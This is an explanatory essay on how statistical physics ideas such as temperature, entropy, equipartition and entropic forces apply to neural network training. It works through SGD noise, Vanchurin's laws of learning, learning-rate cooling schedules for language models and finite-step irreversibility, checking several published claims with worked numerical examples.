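In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner used the theory of disordered magnets to calculate how much a single neuron can learn. She worked out what share of all possible settings of its weights would classify a set of random examples correctly. Each new example rules out some settings, and for a neuron with a large number $N$ of inputs, none are left after about $2N$ examples. Thomas Cover had found the same limit by counting in 1965, but Gardner's method also works for harder questions, such as how many examples the neuron can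 classify with a margin for error.

Diffusion models, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, also borrow from physics, specifically the physics of how ink spreads through water. Physics Today presented the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hopfield and Hinton shared, as a showcase for applying the physics of emergent complexity to neural networks.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the usual analogy between deep learning and statistical physics. The loss corresponds to energy, the parameters to the parts of a physical system, and training noise to temperature. They add that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, partly because it depends on the data.

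### Step size as temperature

We can work out the temperature for a single parameter $w$ with the loss $L = hw^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature of the valley. At each step, the program subtracts $s$ times its estimate of the slope. The estimate is the true slope, $hw$, plus a random error $\epsilon$ with variance $v$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - s(hw + \epsilon) = (1 - sh)\,w - s\epsilon.$$

Once training has settled, the variance of $w$ is the same before and after a step. If we call it $\sigma^2$, then

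$$\sigma^2 = (1-sh)^2\sigma^2 + s^2 v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{sv}{h(2 - sh)} \approx \frac{sv}{2h}.$$

The approximation is good for small steps. With $h = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and $v = 4$, it gives 0.20, and the exact value is 0.21.

A particle in a physical bowl of the same shape would have a variance of $k_BT/h$, so the parameter behaves as if $k_BT$ were $sv/2$. Its jitter adds $h\sigma^2/2 = sv/4$ to the average loss. This amount doesn't depend on the curvature, because a steeper valley confines the parameter more tightly. Stiff and loose vibrations in a warm body likewise have the same average energy, which physicists call *equipartition*.

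Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides the variance of the error by $B$, so doubling the batch lowers the temperature as much as halving the step. Chaudhari and Soatto point out in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) that this fits engineers' experience, since networks trained with larger batches tend to need proportionally larger steps to do well on new data.

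The randomness behind this temperature comes from the choice of examples, not from the computer's heat. Cooling the chip doesn't reduce it, and a program that draws the same batches in the same order will reproduce the same jitter.

### Noise that differs by direction

With many parameters, training has a single temperature only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto found that in small image-recognition networks, almost all the noise lay in 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions.

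Noise that is unequal across parameters can make them circulate. Suppose the loss is $L = w_1^2 + w_1w_2 + w_2^2$, with $w_1$ on the horizontal axis and $w_2$ on the vertical, and the noise affects only $w_1$. If the noise pushes $w_1$ to the right of the minimum, the slope makes $w_2$ drift downwards while $w_1$ returns. If it pushes $w_1$ to the left, $w_2$ drifts upwards. Both paths turn clockwise, so on average the parameters circulate clockwise around the minimum. This couldn't happen at thermal equilibrium, where every path is as common as its reverse.

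Chaudhari and Soatto prove more generally that, in the long run, training minimises the average of some potential, minus the temperature times the entropy of the parameters, much as a body at constant temperature minimises its free energy. But the potential is the same as the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise, the parameters spend most of their time at places other than the minima of the loss, and their most likely paths are closed loops. The proof assumes that training reaches a steady state and that the force driving the parameters around these loops has no sources or sinks.

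They looked for loops by training a small network on shrunken pictures of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The parameters' movements had slow, roughly periodic components and stayed correlated for a long time, unlike simple random jitter. This is only indirect evidence of loops, because the periodic components were spread over a range of frequencies. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) also describes the steady flow in training as rotational and uses its size to measure how far training is from equilibrium.

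### Vanchurin's laws of learning

A network's state includes both its parameters and the activity of its neurons, and the laws that Vanchurin proposes are about the activity. He assumes, rather than measures, how often each pattern of activity occurs. His assumed distribution is the one with the highest entropy for a given average loss, which gives a pattern $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta H(x)}$. Here $1/\beta$ is the temperature, and the loss $H$ measures how far the neurons' activity is from what their inputs should produce.

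In a trained network, the entropy of this distribution splits into two parts:

$$S = S_0(\beta) + C(b, w).$$

The "thermodynamic entropy" $S_0$ depends only on the temperature, and the "complexity" $C$ depends only on the network's biases $b$ and weights $w$. Vanchurin's second law of learning is that $S$ never rises during learning. His first law is that, between equilibrium states at a constant temperature $T$, the average loss $U$ changes by

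$$dU = T\,dS_0 + T\,dC.$$

Vanchurin's formulas imply that the entropy $S_0$ is roughly $\frac{n}{2}\ln U$ plus a constant, where $U$ is the loss and $n$ is the number of directions in which the loss tightly constrains the activity. If $n$ is 100 and the loss falls tenfold, $S_0$ falls by about 115 nats. So the entropy falls mainly because training lowers the loss, which leaves the activity less room to vary. Vanchurin argues for his second law this way, but he doesn't prove that a training step can never raise the entropy.

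He assumes that the system is ergodic, the distribution is a bell curve, and the free energy splits into two parts. He expects ergodicity to fail in some networks, as it does in glass. The law can also fail for the neurons' actual activity. If all the weights start at zero, the hidden neurons respond to every picture in the same way, so their activity has no entropy. Their entropy has to rise for the network to tell a three from an eight.

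Vanchurin tested the theory on two networks of 854 neurons each. As predicted, the complexity of the deeper one fell almost in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. But he calculated the complexity from his own formula, because estimating the real distribution of activity would have taken too much computation. The results are therefore consistent with the theory, but he did not measure the networks' entropy directly.

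Even if the entropy of the neurons' activity were physical entropy, the computer could reduce it by 115 nats at 300 K without breaking the physical second law if it released at least about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ joules of heat.

In *The world as a neural network* (2020), Vanchurin suggests that the universe is a neural network in which random motion produces entropy and learning destroys it. He argues that quantum mechanics approximately describes the network when these two effects balance, and he tries to recover general relativity further from equilibrium. Futurism's *Mind Bender* reports that most of the physicists and machine learning experts it contacted declined to comment on the record, citing scepticism about his conclusions.

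### Cooling a language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, apply the idea of temperature to the way engineers train language models. They start from earlier evidence that the loss resembles a river valley. A few directions are steep, like the sides of the valley, and most are nearly flat, like the river. In their simplified model, the loss is

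$$L(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(y)\,x^2,$$

where $y$ is the position along the river, $x$ is the distance from it, $c$ is the height of the river and $a$ is the steepness of the valley. Large steps take the network downstream faster but make it jitter more between the sides. Engineers therefore often use large steps for most of training and shrink them at the end.

If the step size suddenly drops, the loss due to jitter falls exponentially to the level for the new step size, as a hot object cools to room temperature. Liu and colleagues connect this result to the second law of thermodynamics because the loss never falls below that level.

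Their model also gives the best way to cool. Keeping the old step size leaves the jitter unchanged, and so does a step size of zero. The greatest immediate improvement comes from about half the old size. Repeating the calculation at every step gives the schedule

$$s_t = \frac{s/2}{1 + t/t_h}, \qquad t_h = \frac{2}{as}.$$

In a simulated valley with 10,000 equally steep directions, this schedule beat the alternatives tested. It also fits other researchers' findings about which schedules work well for language models.

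They tested the link between step size and loss on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After 9,000 steps of training, they shrank the step size to various final values over another 1,000 steps. For larger final values, the loss was close to

$$3.145 + 110\,s_{\text{final}},$$

which is a straight line, as predicted. The lowest loss came at a step size of about 0.00005. Below that the loss rose again, which they attribute to cooling the network too fast for it to settle.

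From the slope of the line, they estimate that the model has about five million steep directions, or 4% of its parameters. This estimate assumes that the noise is equally strong in all of these directions. If the noise is as concentrated as Chaudhari and Soatto found, the true number could be quite different.

Liu and colleagues also compare the first law of thermodynamics to the split of the loss into a river part and a valley part. The resemblance is weak, because the law depends on energy being conserved, and the loss isn't. The straight line supports their theory better than the names of the laws do, because the experiment could have contradicted the theory.

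Jitter can also push the network along the river towards wider parts of the valley, with an average force of $-\frac{sv}{4}\frac{a'}{a}$, where $a'$ is the rate at which the steepness changes. Physicists call this an *entropic force*, and it could stop a network from moving downstream if the valley narrows quickly enough. To look for it, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with three step sizes, ended every run at the same step size, and compared runs whose steps added up to the same total. The final losses were nearly equal, so the force was small, at least early in training.

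### Forces from finite steps

Even without random noise, steps of finite size make training irreversible. Suppose $h = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and $w = 10$. One step downhill takes $w$ to 9. A step back uphill, using the slope at 9, takes it only to 9.9. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, show that finite steps follow nearly the same path as smooth gradient flow on a different loss:

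$$F = L + \frac{s}{4}\,|\nabla L|^2.$$

In this example, $F$ has a curvature of 1.05 instead of 1. An exact match would need 1.054.

With random batches, the extra term becomes $s/4$ times the average squared slope over batches, including the noise. The parameters therefore tend to drift to places with less noise, as particles in a fluid often drift towards its colder side. Ziyin and colleagues show that, for small steps, the extra term agrees with a standard measure of entropy production. An ordinary training step often cannot happen in reverse, so they define that measure by adding imaginary noise and then shrinking it to zero. They conclude that training tends to follow the paths that produce the least entropy. Vanchurin expects the best networks to produce as much entropy as possible, but he means the entropy of a distribution over parameters, so the two claims are about different quantities.

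*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) uses the extra term to predict which solution a network will reach. The earlier network has output $abx$, with $x = 1$ and a correct output of 20. If the training labels now have random errors with a variance of 1, then among the pairs of $a$ and $b$ that fit the data, the noise in the slope is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are both about 4.5. With steps of size 0.01, the difference $a^2 - b^2$, which gradient flow would conserve, halves about every 6,900 steps once the network fits the data. At the end, both parameters have slopes of the same average size. The paper proves a similar balance between the layers of larger networks and calls it equipartition. Weight decay pulls towards a balance of the weights instead, so real networks usually end up between the two balances.

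In a test on images of digits, the balance between layers improved as the extra term fell, and was unrelated to the loss. In another test, the researchers trained an image-recognition network and cut the step size after 100 passes through the data. The slopes then grew, as the theory predicts, because large steps had been keeping them small. A second cut, when the steps were already small, had little effect.

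The 2026 paper found a similar effect in a small transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 symbols. After 1,000 steps, the researchers made the step size five times larger or smaller. Larger steps reduced the fluctuations, whereas in a linear model they increased them. Ziyin and colleagues therefore warn against treating the step size as a temperature. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' straight line, probably because the two experiments measure different things. Liu and colleagues changed the step size briefly at the end, when the network had little time to leave its valley, whereas the transformer had time to move to a valley with smaller fluctuations.

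The theory also addresses why separately trained networks often represent data alike. *Neural Thermodynamics* proves that two deep linear networks will have identical hidden representations, apart from rotation and scale, if they minimise the loss with the extra term and without weight decay. This holds even if each network receives a different reversible transformation of the data. But the theorem also implies that every hidden layer matches every other, so the layers cannot do different things. The theorem may explain part of the similarity between real networks, but it explains little about networks that learn from different data.

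Noise does not always lead to flat valleys either. A common argument from entropy is that random motion should usually end in a flat valley, because it contains more good parameter settings than a steep one. In one of the paper's examples, with two inputs and two outputs, the flattest solution has a total curvature of 8. If the label noise on one output has a hundredth of the variance of the noise on the other, the formula gives a total curvature of about 19 for the solution that training favours. The paper's experiments with small networks confirmed that unequal label noise leads to steeper solutions.

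### A speed limit for learning

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) considers a large collection of networks that start from different parameters. Training gradually moves the collection from one distribution over parameters to another. The paper defines the "entropy production" of this process as the average squared speed at which the networks move through parameter space, added up over time, and notes that this differs from physical entropy production, which involves heat.

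His main result, the *Epistemic Speed Limit*, works like a rule about driving. A car that covers a distance $d$ in a time $\tau$ has an average squared speed of at least $(d/\tau)^2$, so its squared speed adds up to at least $d^2/\tau$ over the journey. For the networks,

$$\text{entropy production} \ge \frac{W^2}{\tau},$$

where $W$ is the smallest typical distance that the networks' parameters would have to move to turn the first distribution into the second. If $W$ is 10, the entropy production is at least 1 when training takes 100 units of time, and at least 2 when it takes 50.

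Okanohara suggests that teaching a network easy examples first may help because it makes the path more direct. He also suggests that trained networks find it hard to learn something new because they have all gathered in one region, far from the parameters they would need. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper contains no experiments. He also argues that explosive growth in intelligence would require infinite time, no entropy production or a failure of the theory's assumptions. The inequality gives little support for a limit on intelligence, because it sets no maximum on entropy production. It also depends on arbitrary units. If the loss is multiplied by ten, gradient flow covers the same path in a tenth of the time, although the networks learn the same thing.

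### Would these laws hold under other physics?

Once we write these laws in terms of step sizes and slopes, none of them contains Boltzmann's constant or the temperature of the room. In Goldt and Seifert's model neuron, by contrast, physical heat makes the weights jitter, so a warmer environment would add noise.

People have built computers inside Conway's Game of Life, which has no obvious conservation laws. If such a computer trained a network on the same data with the same random batches, the parameters would still settle at a variance of about $sv/2h$, with the same extra term for finite steps. These laws therefore do not depend on thermodynamics, though they share its mathematics.

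Physics can affect training through the data, which help determine the curvature $h$ and the noise $v$. But the formula for the variance applies equally to a network memorising random labels and to one learning to recognise photographs, so it can't explain why only the second will do better than guessing on new examples.
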